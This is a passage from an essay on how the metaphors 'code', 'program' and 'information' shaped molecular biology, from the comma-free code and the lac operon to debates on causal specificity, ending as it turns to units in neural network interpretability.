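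4. Suppose that ACG makes sense. Two copies in a row give ACGACG. An adaptor that lands one base late finds CGA, and one that lands two bases late finds GAC. Both must therefore be nonsense, so each group can supply at most one triplet.
5. With 20 groups, the code can specify at most twenty amino acids.

The argument so far gives only an upper limit, which may not be reachable. For words of two bases, the same reasoning gives a limit of six amino acids, but Crick and colleagues found that no set of words codes for more than five. For triplets, they gave a rule that does reach the limit of twenty. With the bases in the order A, C, G, U, a triplet makes sense if its second base comes later than its first and its third base does not come later than its second. Two such triplets have C in the middle, six have G and twelve have U.

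AUG and CUA both obey the rule. Joined as AUGCUA, they can be misread as UGC or GCU. UGC is nonsense because G does not come after U in the order, and GCU is nonsense because C does not come after G. The same holds for any two triplets that obey the rule. A reading that starts one base late begins with the second and third bases of a triplet, which never go up in the order. A reading that starts two bases late ends with the first and second bases of the next triplet, which always go up.

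The result explained why there should be exactly twenty amino acids when there are 64 triplets, without assuming any special shapes or chemical forces. But its inventors did not claim to have found the code. They opened their note with Francis Bacon's warning that "the subtlety of nature is greater many times than the subtlety of argument", and ended by saying that the problem was a nice one even if it had no biological importance.

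Gamow had already derived the number twenty from different premises. His triplets overlapped, all 64 of them coded for amino acids, and the amino acids fitted directly into the DNA. In the comma-free code, the triplets did not overlap and 44 of them coded for nothing. The two schemes could not both be right, so reaching twenty was weak evidence for either. Theorists knew the number in advance and could look for premises that gave it.

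### What the cell extract showed

Marshall Nirenberg and Heinrich Matthaei, of the US National Institutes of Health, approached the genetic code through biochemistry. Their paper *The Dependence of Cell-Free Protein Synthesis in E. coli* (1961) describes a system that makes protein without living cells. They ground up the bacterium *Escherichia coli*, removed whole cells and debris in a centrifuge, and added an enzyme that destroys DNA. The remaining extract contained ribosomes and the other molecules needed to assemble a protein. To this they added a source of energy, amino acids (one of them radioactive), and RNA of their choice. They then separated out the protein and measured its radioactivity to find how much of the labelled amino acid it had taken up.

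They first tried natural RNA. RNA from ribosomes increased the uptake of every amino acid they tested, and RNA from a virus that infects tobacco plants increased it much more. Then they added poly-U, an artificial RNA whose only base is uracil. Nobody could yet read the sequence of a natural RNA, but they knew the sequence of poly-U because every base was the same.

With labelled phenylalanine and no added RNA, the protein gave 44 counts of radioactivity per minute per milligram. Ten micrograms of poly-U raised this to 39,800. Chains of adenine gave 50, chains of cytosine 38, and chains with adenine and uracil in random order 53. Poly-U had little effect on the uptake of seventeen other amino acids. The reaction still needed ribosomes, and it stopped when the researchers added an enzyme that destroys RNA. The product dissolved in the same unusual solvent as a known chain of phenylalanine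 and resisted acid to the same degree.

Nirenberg and Matthaei concluded that one or more uracil units code for phenylalanine, but left the exact number open. If the codon has three bases, it must be UUU, which Crick and colleagues had ruled out in the second step of their derivation. A note they added just before publication reported that chains of cytosine cause the uptake of proline, which made CCC meaningful as well.

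The theory failed because the cell uses the first solution, which Crick and colleagues had set aside. The ribosome starts reading at a definite place, so it doesn't matter that UUU would also appear if reading started in the wrong place.

Crick, Brenner, Leslie Barnett and Richard Watts-Tobin tested the idea of a fixed starting point in the same year. They used proflavin, a flat molecule that slips between base pairs and causes a cell to insert or delete bases when it copies DNA. In the sequence ABC ABC ABC, an extra X after the first B gives ABX CAB CAB C, and every later triplet is wrong. Removing one base further along gives ABX CAB ABC, which corrects the triplets after that point. The team called their first mutation "plus" and those that corrected it "minus". Two mutations of the same sign left a virus gene useless, but three could restore it, so the team inferred that a codon has three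 bases or a multiple of three.

This reasoning was less secure than later accounts suggest. Losick (2025), in *Revisiting a Breathtaking Publication in the History of Molecular Biology*, points out that other biologists had sequenced some of the mutants by 1987. One "minus" mutation inserted two bases, while two others each deleted one. Together, the three changed the gene's length by 2 − 1 − 1 = 0, which would restore the reading whether codons had three, four or five bases. The better evidence was in another table of the paper by Crick's team. Combining the two-base insertion with a "plus" mutation that inserts one base also restored the gene, and this combination adds 2 + 1 = 3 bases, exactly one triplet. Crick's team had the right answer, but they could not have known which of their results best supported it.

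By 1966 biochemists had found the meaning of all 64 triplets. Sixty-one specify amino acids, and three (UAA, UAG and UGA) mark the end of the chain. Leucine, serine and arginine have six codons each, while methionine and tryptophan have only one. Each of the four forbidden repeats specifies an amino acid.

| | Gamow's diamond code | Comma-free code | Code found in cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do triplets overlap? | Yes | No | No |
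| Triplets that specify an amino acid | 64 | 20 | 61 |
| Triplets for each amino acid | 2 or 4 | 1 | 1 to 6 |
| How the cell avoids misreading | Every position begins a triplet | Misplaced triplets mean nothing | It reads from a fixed start |
| Why twenty amino acids? | The number of possible diamonds | The number of rotation groups | The arithmetic gives no reason |

### How much the metaphor contributed

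Biochemists knew before 1953 that something must put amino acids in order, so the question did not come entirely from the metaphor. Some researchers also worked on it without using the word "code". Stegmann found that the biochemist Alexander Dounce wrote of "schemes" and "assignments", and that Gamow used "translation procedure" in his first paper and only gradually settled on "code".

The comparison let researchers separate the question from most of the chemistry. A message in Morse code means the same thing whether it travels as sound or light. In 1957, Crick and his colleagues described the coding problem as a formal one that didn't even require specifying whether the nucleic acid was RNA or DNA. They assumed that the order of the bases matters, but not the three-dimensional shape of the whole template. Gamow had assumed the same, since in his scheme the bases around a hole decided which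 amino acid fitted it. Nobody had proved this, but without some such assumption the problem would have included the folding of every molecule involved. The assumption turned out to be correct, and Brenner's proof depended on it.

Stegmann also argues that "code" was a better word than neutral alternatives such as "scheme". A scheme can pair any two sets of things, such as guests and tables. A code is a pairing that lets someone produce one sequence from another, which is what the cell does. All the codes that theorists proposed before 1961 were wrong, but they were specific claims about how the mechanism might work that scientists could test against evidence.

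The drawback was that theorists judged their proposals partly as designs. People who invent codes try to avoid ambiguity and waste, and the comma-free code avoids both very well. There are 288 such codes, according to Edge's *Beautiful, Elegant, And … Absolutely Wrong*, and the real genetic code is not one of them. Hayes remarks in *Ode to the Code* that some invented codes were so ingenious that the real one seemed a bit disappointing.

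The real genetic code is disappointing only by the standard the theorists had chosen. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is close to the best possible at limiting the damage from errors, because many changes to a single base leave the amino acid the same or substitute a chemically similar one. In a comma-free code, where 44 of the 64 triplets are meaningless, many more changes would have left a gap in the message. Evolution had favoured tolerance of mistakes over economy. The theorists' mistake was to treat a neat explanation of the number twenty as a sign of truth. It is also tempting to make this mistake with elegant hypotheses about neural networks, such as superposition.

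The answer came from biochemistry. Nirenberg and Matthaei cited work on ribosomes, viruses and RNA, but none of the papers that had proposed coding schemes. They still described their result as the code for phenylalanine. Seen as part of the coding problem, the huge rise in radioactivity was the first entry in a table of 64, and it was obvious what to look for next. The theorists deserve credit for the form of the answer, although they had failed to find the answer itself by reasoning alone.

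### How far the word "code" reaches

The historian Lily Kay was more critical of the whole vocabulary. In *Who Wrote the Book of Life?* (2000), she argued that biologists had come to take a metaphor literally. In her view, they had used "information" to stand for biological specificity, the fact that particular molecules act on or produce particular others. Otto's review of the book quotes her conclusion that the term is "a metaphor of a metaphor and thus a signifier without a referent".

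Kay traced the language to wartime codebreaking, the rise of information technology and the military connections of researchers like Gamow. She thought the metaphors then shaped later experiments, and that they were influential partly because people confused the form of a message with its meaning. Uddin (2002), in another review of the book, explains that information theory deals only with form, whereas biologists often speak as if genes carried meaning.

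Kay may be right about where the word came from, but this doesn't show that it is empty. The word passes the test that Cummiskey applied to "phlogiston" if researchers found something roughly like what the metaphor implied. They looked for a rule that links bases to amino acids and found one. Stegmann's study of letters and notebooks from the 1950s also counts against Kay on this point, because "code" there referred to definite proposals about molecules and implied nothing about meaning.

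Otto objects that a computer program can translate an RNA sequence into the protein's amino acid sequence. This is a good defence of "code", but he also claims that DNA contains all the instructions for the workings of the cell and the organism. The codon table does not support that claim, and Kay's criticism is stronger against it.

Godfrey-Smith distinguishes these two claims. He accepts that genes code for the order of amino acids, because the process shares some unusual features with a real code. The template is a different kind of molecule from the product, so a rule has to connect them. Each triplet specifies the same amino acid whatever its neighbours are. The rule also seems largely arbitrary, since the chemistry of phenylalanine does not explain why UUU specifies it. The pairing depends on the adaptors and the enzymes that load them, and different ones would have produced a different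 code.

Godfrey-Smith argues that coding ends there. Genes affect a protein's folded shape, an animal's camouflage and perhaps its tendency to cooperate, but they don't code for any of these. A message can have effects that aren't part of its content. Someone who orders an extra-large pizza, knowing that this will make the delivery late, hasn't ordered a late delivery. Godfrey-Smith finds the mistake in a passage on evolutionary psychology by Frank Sulloway, who treats the moderate heritability of traits such as empathy as a reason to believe in genes that "code for" altruism. Heritability is a statistical association, and we don't say that an environment codes for a trait just because the two are associated.

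To show how little depends on coding, Godfrey-Smith imagines a world in which genes are made of protein, an idea some biologists took seriously before they knew that genes are made of DNA. In this world, each gene is a stretched-out sample of a protein, and small connector molecules line up matching amino acids beside it to make a copy. These genes contain no code, because each product copies its template. But once the cell has made its proteins, everything continues much as it does now. Embryos develop, offspring resemble their parents and natural selection works. If so, coding belongs to one step in making proteins and can't be what gives genes their importance in development or evolution.

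Stegmann thinks this argument relies too heavily on arbitrariness. In Gamow's scheme an amino acid fitted directly into a hole, so the pairing was not arbitrary, yet Gamow and Crick called it a code. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that almost any cause looks arbitrarily related to its effect if there are enough steps between them. Both objections concern the reasons for using the word "code" within protein synthesis, and neither extends coding beyond the amino acid sequence. Godfrey-Smith admits that biologists could describe protein synthesis in terms of templates and lose little.

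Godfrey-Smith's imaginary cells would still have to make the right proteins at the right times. They could switch their protein genes on and off in sequence as an embryo grew, and a biologist watching them might well say they were following a program. He therefore treats the genetic code and the genetic program as separate ideas, and the discovery of the code is not evidence for the program.

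## "Genetic program" and "genetic information": how metaphors supplied explanations

A nerve cell and a liver cell from the same animal have the same genes and use the same genetic code, so the code can't explain why the cells differ. In 1961 biologists began to explain such differences by saying that the genome also contains a program. They offered "program", and later "information", as an answer, whereas they had used "code" to state a problem. Historians and philosophers have argued ever since about how much this answer explained.

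### Two papers from 1961

Most accounts trace the "genetic program" to two 1961 papers, although that exact phrase appears in neither. In June, François Jacob and Jacques Monod, of the Pasteur Institute in Paris, published a long review of how bacteria control protein production. In November, Ernst Mayr, an evolutionary biologist at Harvard, published a short philosophical essay. Neither paper mentions the other. Peluffo (2015), in *The "Genetic Program"*, compared them using their authors' letters and unpublished manuscripts.

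Jacob and Monod used the word "program" only in a speculative final paragraph. They wrote that the older view treated the genome as a mosaic of separate blueprints, one for each component of the cell. Their own work suggested that the genome also contained "a co-ordinated program of protein synthesis" and the means to control its execution, so the program was only one part of the genome. They thought it might help explain how cells with identical genes come to behave differently in an embryo or a cancer. The historian Michel Morange has suggested that they may have had in mind a schedule, like the list of steps before a rocket launch, more than a computer.

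Mayr was trying to explain why living things appear to act for a purpose, as when a bird migrates before the winter food shortage. The vitalists had explained such behaviour by a special vital force. Mayr pointed out that a computer can also act purposefully if somebody has programmed it, and he argued that natural selection had programmed organisms. He separated the proximate causes of the bird's departure (its physiology and the weather) from the ultimate causes (the lack of food in winter and thousands of generations of selection). Mayr's program was the whole DNA code of the fertilised egg, and it governed behaviour as well as the body.

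The word therefore had two uses from the start. Jacob and Monod used it for the coordination of genes, which they could study by experiment, and Mayr used it to make talk of purpose scientifically respectable. Peluffo suspects that the two uses have a common origin, since Monod had lectured at Harvard in 1958 and shared several friends with Mayr. But Peluffo found no record that the two men met before 1961, and thinks it likely that biologists were already using the metaphor informally.

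### How the lac operon works

Experiments supported Jacob and Monod's idea of a genetic program. The bacterium *Escherichia coli* can live on lactose, the sugar in milk. One protein, a permease, brings the sugar into the cell, and an enzyme called β-galactosidase splits it. A third protein, an acetylase, appears along with them. Ordinary bacteria make all three only when lactose or a similar substance is present, but some mutants make them all the time.

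In *L'opéron* (1960), Jacob, Perrin and colleagues explained this with two kinds of gene. Structural genes specify proteins, and a regulatory gene specifies a repressor, a substance that keeps the structural genes inactive. The team proposed that the repressor acts through a site next to the structural genes, which they called the operator. An operator and the genes it controls make up an operon.

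1. Without lactose, the repressor sits on the operator, and the cell hardly transcribes the genes beside it.
2. When lactose arrives, the cell turns a little of it into a related sugar, which attaches to the repressor and loosens its hold on the operator.
3. The cell transcribes the genes and makes the three proteins.
4. When the lactose runs out, the repressor returns to the operator and production stops.

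In 1960 the operator was only a hypothesis, but it led to an unusual prediction. The repressor can move around the cell, while the operator is a fixed piece of DNA. Jacob and colleagues could give a bacterium a second copy of the lactose genes and look for mutations in one copy. A broken repressor gene should have no effect, because the other copy still supplies the repressor. But an operator that no longer responds to the repressor should leave the genes next to it permanently switched on, but not those on the other piece of DNA.

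| Change to copy A | Genes on copy A, without lactose | Genes on copy B, without lactose |
|---|---|---|
| None | Off | Off |
| Repressor gene broken | Off | Off |
| Operator insensitive to the repressor | On | Off |

To find out which copy was active, the team used versions of the β-galactosidase gene that produce an inactive protein, and measured that protein separately with antibodies. The results matched the last row of the table. Production without lactose was only partial, but it came entirely from genes on the same piece of DNA as the altered operator. The team also found mutants that had lost both the permease and β-galactosidase, apparently through a single small change, and attributed the loss to a damaged operator.

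The operon gave "program" a definite meaning because it contains a condition and an action: if lactose is present, make these proteins. Since one gene's product can switch other genes on or off, a series of such switches could in principle produce events in a fixed order, an idea missing from the picture of separate blueprints.

It is less clear that the metaphor helped anyone discover it. The 1960 paper doesn't use the word "program". Peluffo also describes a 180-page book that Monod dictated in 1959 and never published. In it, Monod covers much of the same material as the 1961 review and suggests that the control of bacterial genes might one day explain how cells become different, again without calling this a program. Its title, *Cybernétique enzymatique*, does refer to cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. Comparisons with machines were therefore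 part of Monod's thinking, but "program" seems to be a name for a finding he and Jacob already had.

The finding was also less general than they had hoped. According to an online bibliography's entry on *L'opéron*, the original theory had a repressor controlling every operon. Biologists later found genes that other molecules switch on, and controls that act after transcription has begun. They could make these discoveries because the operon model was specific enough to be wrong about particular genes.

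### Whether a program explains development

Mayr and Jacob later used the metaphor much more broadly. In 1982 Mayr wrote that "all manifestations of development and life are controlled by genetic programs". In a television interview in 1979, Jacob said that the chromosomes of a human embryo contain the instructions for making the necessary molecules at the right time and place, but that biologists had "simply no idea" how this worked or what language the program was in. He also saw limits to what the program explained. It accounted for two humans having a human child, but he thought that dividing a person's intellect into inherited and acquired parts was like dividing Romeo's love for Juliet that way.

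Susan Oyama, a philosopher of biology, argued in 1985 that the language of genetic programs and information hides what it is supposed to explain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that she and other critics compared it to preformationism, the old theory that an organism begins as a miniature of itself and only has to grow. Preformationists did not explain how a hand forms, because they assumed the hand was there from the beginning. Biologists who say that DNA contains the instructions for a hand have replaced the tiny hand with a description of one, and they still have to explain how an embryo without hands develops them.

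A biologist who knows about the operator in the lactose system can predict which genes will stay on if it changes, but nobody can make a similar prediction from the statement that the instructions for a hand are in the DNA. Mayr came close to conceding this point in a 1991 letter to Jacob that Peluffo found in the archives. He wrote that if one replaces the vitalists' terms for the life force with "genetic program", most of what they said "makes perfectly good sense". He apparently meant this in the vitalists' favour. But if "genetic program" can replace their terms so easily, it can't explain much by itself.

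Evelyn Fox Keller, a historian and philosopher of science, raised a different objection in 2000. A computer needs both a program and data, and she argued that biologists could equally well call the cell the program and the DNA part of its data. In a bacterium, the proteins already present determine which genes the cell transcribes, much as a program determines which files a computer opens. But the genes also determine which proteins are present. Jacob had noticed this circularity himself, writing in 1970 that only the products of the genetic message can interpret it (quoted in Rheinberger 2023). Unlike a program, which can be stored on one machine and run on another, a genome does nothing without a cell that earlier genomes helped to build.

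Peluffo defends the 1961 review against Keller. Jacob and Monod had listed the program separately from the blueprints and from the means of carrying it out, so they had not treated all DNA as a program sufficient to make an organism. This is a fair defence of what they wrote in 1961, but it does little to defend Mayr, who meant his program to cover all of development and behaviour.

### The parity thesis

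Some critics went further and questioned whether genes have any special role in development. Developmental systems theory treats an organism as the product of many interacting resources, including genes, cell structures and surroundings. Its supporters defend the parity thesis, which denies that the causes of development divide neatly into two kinds, DNA and everything else. Membranes, organelles and chemical marks on DNA also pass from parent to offspring and make them alike. A change in a gene can have a reliable effect when the environment is held constant, but so can a change in the environment when the genes are held constant.

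Supporters of the thesis drew on the geneticist Richard Lewontin, who had argued that one usually can't say how much of a trait is due to genes and how much to environment. Suppose that a plant's height in centimetres is a genetic factor of 4 multiplied by a light factor of 5. The plant is 20 centimetres tall, but it makes no sense to ask how many of the 20 come from its genes, because the height would be zero if either factor were zero.

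This example shows that both causes are necessary, but not that they play the same role. The philosopher Ulrich Stegmann has argued that some readings of the parity thesis are trivial, such as that genes and environments are both causes, while the more interesting ones are controversial. Other critics accepted that genes are not unique but still distinguished them from most other causes. Kim Sterelny, Kelly Smith and Michael Dickison held that genes carry information, as do some other mechanisms that evolved to guide development, such as song learning in birds. Nicholas Shea attributed such information only to systems whose function is inheritance, which excludes most features of the environment.

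Paul Griffiths, one of the thesis's main defenders, later gave up its strong form. He and Karola Stotz now accept that nucleic acids have a distinctive role as templates for proteins. In *Genetic, epigenetic and exogenetic information*, they call genetic inheritance the key innovation in the evolution of heredity, while still giving other inherited factors an important role. The concession is well founded, because changing one base can replace a single amino acid in one protein, whereas a change of temperature may speed up or slow down production of thousands of proteins. Griffiths and Stotz returned to the idea of information to define this difference precisely.

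### Counting the bits in an organism

In 1948 Claude Shannon, an American mathematician and engineer, published a theory of how to send messages reliably over a noisy channel. He measured the uncertainty of a source, which he called its entropy. If a variable *X* takes each of its values *x* with probability *p*(*x*), its entropy in bits is

*H*(*X*) = −Σ *p*(*x*) × log₂ *p*(*x*)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A position in DNA where all four bases are equally likely has 2 bits, because two yes-or-no questions are enough to identify the base. The mutual information between two variables is the amount by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other:

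*I*(*X*;*Y*) = *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y*|*X*)

Here *H*(*Y*|*X*) is the average uncertainty about *Y* that remains once *X* is known. Swapping *X* and *Y* does not change the result.

Biologists soon borrowed from this theory. The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane wrote in 1948 that a mutation "seems to be a bit of noise" that becomes part of a message. Shortly afterwards, Henry Quastler and Sidney Dancoff compared the chromosome to "a linear coded tape of instructions" and calculated the information content of living things. In 1952 Quastler organised a symposium on information theory in biology.

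A protein of 300 amino acids is encoded by 900 bases. If all four bases are equally likely at every position, the sequence has 900 × 2 = 1,800 bits. Counting the possible amino acids instead gives 300 × log₂ 20, or about 1,297 bits, so the answer depends on which alternatives one counts. By the first method, every sequence of 900 bases has 1,800 bits, whether it specifies a working enzyme or has no function. Such counts therefore can't show how much of the genome has a function, which biologists still disagree about.

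The count therefore doesn't support the word "instructions" in Quastler and Dancoff's comparison. Yet participants in the 1952 symposium were already combining the two ideas. One of them, Kenyon Tweedell, described the information content of a fertilised egg as "a set of instructions" and wrote that a part of the embryo would behave "as if preformed" if the relevant section of the instructions lay in the right zone. Tweedell meant the comparison with preformation as an explanation, though Oyama would use it as a criticism more than thirty years later.

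### Crick's narrower definition

Watson and Crick wrote of "genetic information" in 1953 without making clear what it consisted of. Crick defined it in a lecture in September 1957, in which he distinguished the flows of energy, matter and information in the making of proteins. The published version, *On Protein Synthesis* (1958), defines information as "the precise determination of sequence", meaning the order of bases in a nucleic acid or of amino acids in a protein. The definition does not mention bodies, behaviour or meaning.

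It allowed Crick to set aside a problem he couldn't yet solve. Proteins work because of their three-dimensional shape, and biochemists had no easy way of studying how they fold. Crick thought the order of the amino acids probably determines the folding, so the cell only has to get the order right. He warned readers that treating the ordering and the folding separately was itself an assumption.

He also stated two principles. The sequence hypothesis, which the coding problem had assumed, is that the order of bases is a code for the order of amino acids. The central dogma is that information that has passed into protein cannot get out again, either into another protein or back into a nucleic acid. Crick admitted that the direct evidence for both was "negligible", but he cited an experiment to show what such evidence would look like. The tobacco mosaic virus consists of RNA and protein, and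 its strains differ in their amino acids. Heinz Fraenkel-Conrat had combined the RNA of one strain with the protein of another and infected plants with the hybrid. The new viruses closely resembled the strain that had supplied the RNA. If that strain's protein lacked the amino acid histidine, so did the protein of the new viruses. The RNA had therefore determined the new protein's sequence, which the plant had not copied from the hybrid's protein.

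Crick's definition was also precise enough to settle a later dispute. Cobb (2017) recounts in *60 years ago, Francis Crick changed the logic of biology* that after scientists discovered an enzyme that makes DNA from RNA in 1970, the journal *Nature* announced "Central dogma reversed". But Crick had never ruled out a transfer from RNA to DNA, only transfers out of protein. Many people had learned the dogma as "DNA makes RNA makes protein", which is a different claim. Prions, infectious proteins that cause diseases such as scrapie in sheep, are not an exception either, because they change the shape of other proteins but do not determine their sequence.

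Crick kept to this usage. In letters from 1998 quoted by Stotz and Griffiths, he called "information" merely "a convenient shorthand for the underlying causal effect". On this view, the word refers to one thing the chemistry does, putting units in a particular order, and not to an additional cause.

### From sequence to meaning

The word did not keep this narrow sense. In 1961 Jacob and Monod wrote that ribosomes can make different proteins according to "specific instructions", in a passage that the Harvard web page *PaJoMo ZI Mutation Graph* reproduces. This did little harm, since a reader could replace "instructions" with "the order of bases" without making the sentence false. The same replacement fails for Mayr's 1982 statement that the genome is a set of instructions that the cell translates into an individual organism, because, as Godfrey-Smith argued, genes code only for the order of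 amino acids.

Unlike the order of bases, an instruction can also be disobeyed. Philosophers call this kind of information semantic. A vervet monkey's alarm call for a snake is about the snake, but the snake isn't about the call. If there is no snake, the call is false. Semantic information therefore has a direction and can be wrong, and not everything carries it.

| | Shannon's mutual information | Crick's information | Semantic information |
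|---|---|---|---|
| What it concerns | How far knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another | What determines the order of units in a molecule | What a signal is about |
| Does it have a direction? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Can it be false? | No | No | Yes |
| Do genes carry it? | Yes, like almost everything else | Yes | Disputed |

Sahotra Sarkar, a philosopher of biology, argued in 1996 that "information" in molecular biology is "a metaphor that masquerades as a theoretical concept". He pointed to research from the 1960s and 1970s showing that protein synthesis depends on its context much more than a simple code suggests. He thought the word misled biologists about the explanations open to them. He later allowed that genes could carry information, as long as nobody concluded from this that genes were a special kind of cause.

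The evolutionary biologist John Maynard Smith defended the stronger view in 2000 by appealing to biological function. A trait's function is what natural selection favoured it for doing. A trait can fail to perform its function, so this account allows for error. It also distinguishes genes from environmental causes such as temperature, which affects how an embryo develops but did not evolve to do so. A function does not have to be the most common effect. Most acorns rot, so an acorn's genes correlate better with rotting than with growing into an oak, but only growing into an oak is their function. Maynard Smith also supported the view by noting that the genetic code, like words, is arbitrary.

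The obvious difficulty with Maynard Smith's account is that hearts have a function too, and nobody thinks a heart carries a message about pumping blood. Stotz and Griffiths raise a deeper objection by imagining two embryos with the same gene, which one inherited from a long line of ancestors and the other acquired by a new mutation. On Maynard Smith's account, only the inherited gene carries information, because only it has a history of selection. Yet the two embryos develop in the same way, so this kind of information cannot be what causes development. It may still help to explain why the gene became common, which is an answer to Mayr's question about ultimate causes.

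Griffiths was more critical in 2001, before his work with Stotz on measuring information. Genes carry information in Shannon's sense, but so does any environmental factor that correlates with the outcome, so this sense can't give genes a privileged role. The narrower connection between bases and amino acids is real, but it covers only a small part of biology. He concluded that biologists would do better without the general idea of genetic information. His argument is strong against anyone who defends the broad use by pointing to the narrow one. But he assumes that a concept must single out genes to be worth having, which Sarkar, for one, did not require.

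In 2011, Arnon Levy proposed a compromise called fictionalism. He argued that genetic messages have no real sender, but that biologists understand cells better by imagining one. If they think of one molecule as a signal and another as its receiver, they can see which differences in the first matter to the second and ignore the rest of the chemistry. Levy called information a liminal metaphor, one that its users barely notice. This describes biologists' habits well, but it also suggests a danger, because people who barely notice a metaphor have no reason to check where it stops being accurate, whereas an engineer who treats a surface as frictionless knows that it isn't.

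### Information as a way of finding cases

Sterner (2014), in *The Practical Value of Biological Information for Research*, objected that both sides expected the concept to serve as a finished theory. Biologists also need concepts for deciding which cases to collect. He compared this to staining bacteria with chemicals, which sorts them into species without explaining what a species is.

He proposed two tests for biological information. A mechanism's output must vary with its input, and this variation must help the organism survive or reproduce. He argued that any system with real meaning should pass both tests, because a signal that never varies with its subject can't be about it. But passing them doesn't prove that a system has meaning. Researchers can therefore collect cases before they agree on a theory.

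His example comes from systems biology, the field from which Olah's group at OpenAI took the word "motif". In one common motif, gene X switches on genes Y and Z, but Z becomes active only when the products of both X and Y are present. Suppose Y's product takes ten minutes to build up. If sugar outside the cell switches X on for five minutes, Z never starts. If the sugar lasts for thirty minutes, Z is active for about twenty. When the sugar disappears, X's product soon decays and Z stops almost at once, even though some of Y's product remains. The motif therefore delays switching Z on but not switching it off.

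If Z specifies an enzyme for digesting the sugar, this delay keeps the cell from spending energy on making the enzyme when the sugar is about to run out. Erez Dekel, Shmoolik Mangan and Uri Alon found in computer simulations that the motif helps when brief bursts are common and responding to them burdens the cell. They described such motifs as carrying out "information processing". Here the phrase refers to a measurable response, and the simulations give a reason to think the response is useful, whether or not the cell understands anything about sugar.

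Sterner's proposal shows that a metaphor can be useful before a theory supports it. But most of the usefulness comes from the two tests, because biologists who called the motif a filter and applied the same tests would have collected the same cases.

### Correlation and intervention

Griffiths, Stotz and others have since tried to measure what is distinctive about genes. They began with causal specificity, an idea that the philosopher James Woodward had developed. An ordinary light switch has two settings and gives two levels of light. A dimmer has many, so it allows finer control and is a more specific cause. Griffiths, Pocheville and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring Causal Specificity*, turned this into a quantity. They took Shannon's mutual information and replaced the observed cause with one that a researcher sets:

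*I*(*Ĉ*;*E*) = *H*(*E*) − *H*(*E*|*Ĉ*)

*C* is the cause and *E* is the effect. The hat on *C* means that somebody has intervened to fix its value, overriding whatever would otherwise have determined it.

The hat makes a large difference, as two proteins in the lactose system show. If half the bacteria in a population have lactose, that half contains both the acetylase (*C*) and β-galactosidase (*E*), and the other half contains neither, so *H*(*E*) = 1 bit. Anyone who knows whether a bacterium contains the acetylase also knows whether it contains β-galactosidase, so *H*(*E*|*C*) = 0. The correlation therefore carries 1 − 0 = 1 bit, the maximum for two variables with two values each.

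Now suppose a researcher tosses a coin for each bacterium, adding the acetylase on heads and removing it on tails. If the acetylase does not affect β-galactosidase, half the bacteria in each group will contain β-galactosidase. Knowing how the coin fell leaves the full 1 bit of uncertainty about whether a bacterium contains β-galactosidase, so *I*(*Ĉ*;*E*) = 1 − 1 = 0 bits.

| How the acetylase is determined | Both proteins | Acetylase only | β-galactosidase only | Neither | Mutual information |
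|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By the operon | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1 bit |
| By the coin | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 bits |

The two proteins occur together because they have a common cause. A probe of a neural network can mislead in the same way as this correlation when it detects a property that the network does not use. If the researcher used the coin to decide whether to disable the repressor or lock it onto the operator, β-galactosidase would be present when the repressor was disabled and absent when it was locked, and the result would be 1 bit again. The new measure also has a direction, since changing the repressor changes the enzyme, but adding the enzyme need not change the repressor.

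Causal specificity explains why a protein that triggers the growth of a whole organ may still carry very little information about it. A protein that is either present or absent can carry at most 1 bit about anything. Developmental biologists call such a trigger permissive, and contrast it with instructive causes, which affect what kind of thing develops. *Causal specificity and the instructive–permissive distinction* (Calcott, 2017) uses a measure of causal specificity to explore this contrast.

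The measure did not always give genes the higher score. Animal cells often cut sections out of a gene's RNA copy and join the rest, a process called splicing. By keeping different sections, they can make different proteins from one gene. The fruit fly gene *DSCAM* has 38,016 possible protein versions. Griffiths, Pocheville and colleagues considered the nerve cells in a single fly's brain and assumed that all the versions were equally likely, which gave splicing a specificity of log₂ 38,016, or about 15.2 bits. They gave the DNA 0 bits, because it is the same in all those cells. For a large group of vertebrate genes, the two scores were nearly equal, at 7.2 bits for splicing and 6.6 for DNA.

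Weber, in *Which Kind of Causal Specificity Matters Biologically?*, accepted the formula but not the comparison. The versions are probably not equally common, and if a few dominate, the figure for splicing would fall. More importantly, he thought biologists care about variation that could arise through normal natural processes as well as the variation in one brain. A mutation can easily change the DNA sequence and with it the protein. Different splicing enzymes would mostly fail to recognise where to cut the existing RNA, so they would produce no splicing instead of many new proteins. On this view, DNA has a great deal of unused variation and splicing has almost none.

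Both calculations can be correct, because they answer different questions. Splicing explains why two nerve cells in one fly have different versions of the protein, and DNA explains many of the differences between flies. Griffiths, Pocheville and colleagues had themselves shown that causal specificity has no definite value until someone assigns a probability to each state of the cause. Bourrat also points out in *Variation of information as a measure of one-to-one causal specificity* that most existing measures of specificity capture only one of at least two concepts. A codon fully determines the amino acid, for instance, but the relation is not one-to-one, because six different codons specify leucine.

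This measure made the dispute over parity partly a matter of calculation. Stotz and Griffiths call causal specificity about a molecule's sequence "Crick information", and they find it in splicing factors and other regulators as well as in genes. Environmental signals can also affect which sequence a cell makes by acting through these regulators. Stotz and Griffiths's account keeps Crick's definition of information but drops his assumption that nucleic acids are its only source.

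The repair was only partial, because the formula does not define what it would mean for a cause to be true or false. A biologist can measure how specifically a gene affects a protein, but the result does not support the claim that the gene describes a hand or instructs an animal to migrate. "Program" and "information" improved explanations when they referred to something researchers could test or measure, such as a switch next to a gene or the order of amino acids. They were misleading when biologists applied them to whole organisms and relied on the authority of computing or Shannon's theory without using the definitions that had earned that authority.

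## Cells, genes and features: how the metaphor chooses the unit

Biologists who argued about genetic information at least agreed that DNA is a sequence of bases and a protein is a sequence of amino acids, but interpretability researchers have not agreed on what the parts of a neural network are. Over fifteen years they have studied neurons, switched to features, and begun to return to neurons, often basing their idea of a unit on the cell or the gene.

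### What makes the cell a good unit

A cell has a membrane around it, so two people looking at the same piece of onion skin will draw the same boundaries and count the same number of cells with any microscope that is strong enough. A cell can also do a lot by itself, since many kinds keep living and dividing in a dish. There are awkward cases, such as the muscle fibres that form when many cells fuse, but a membrane almost always marks out a single cell.

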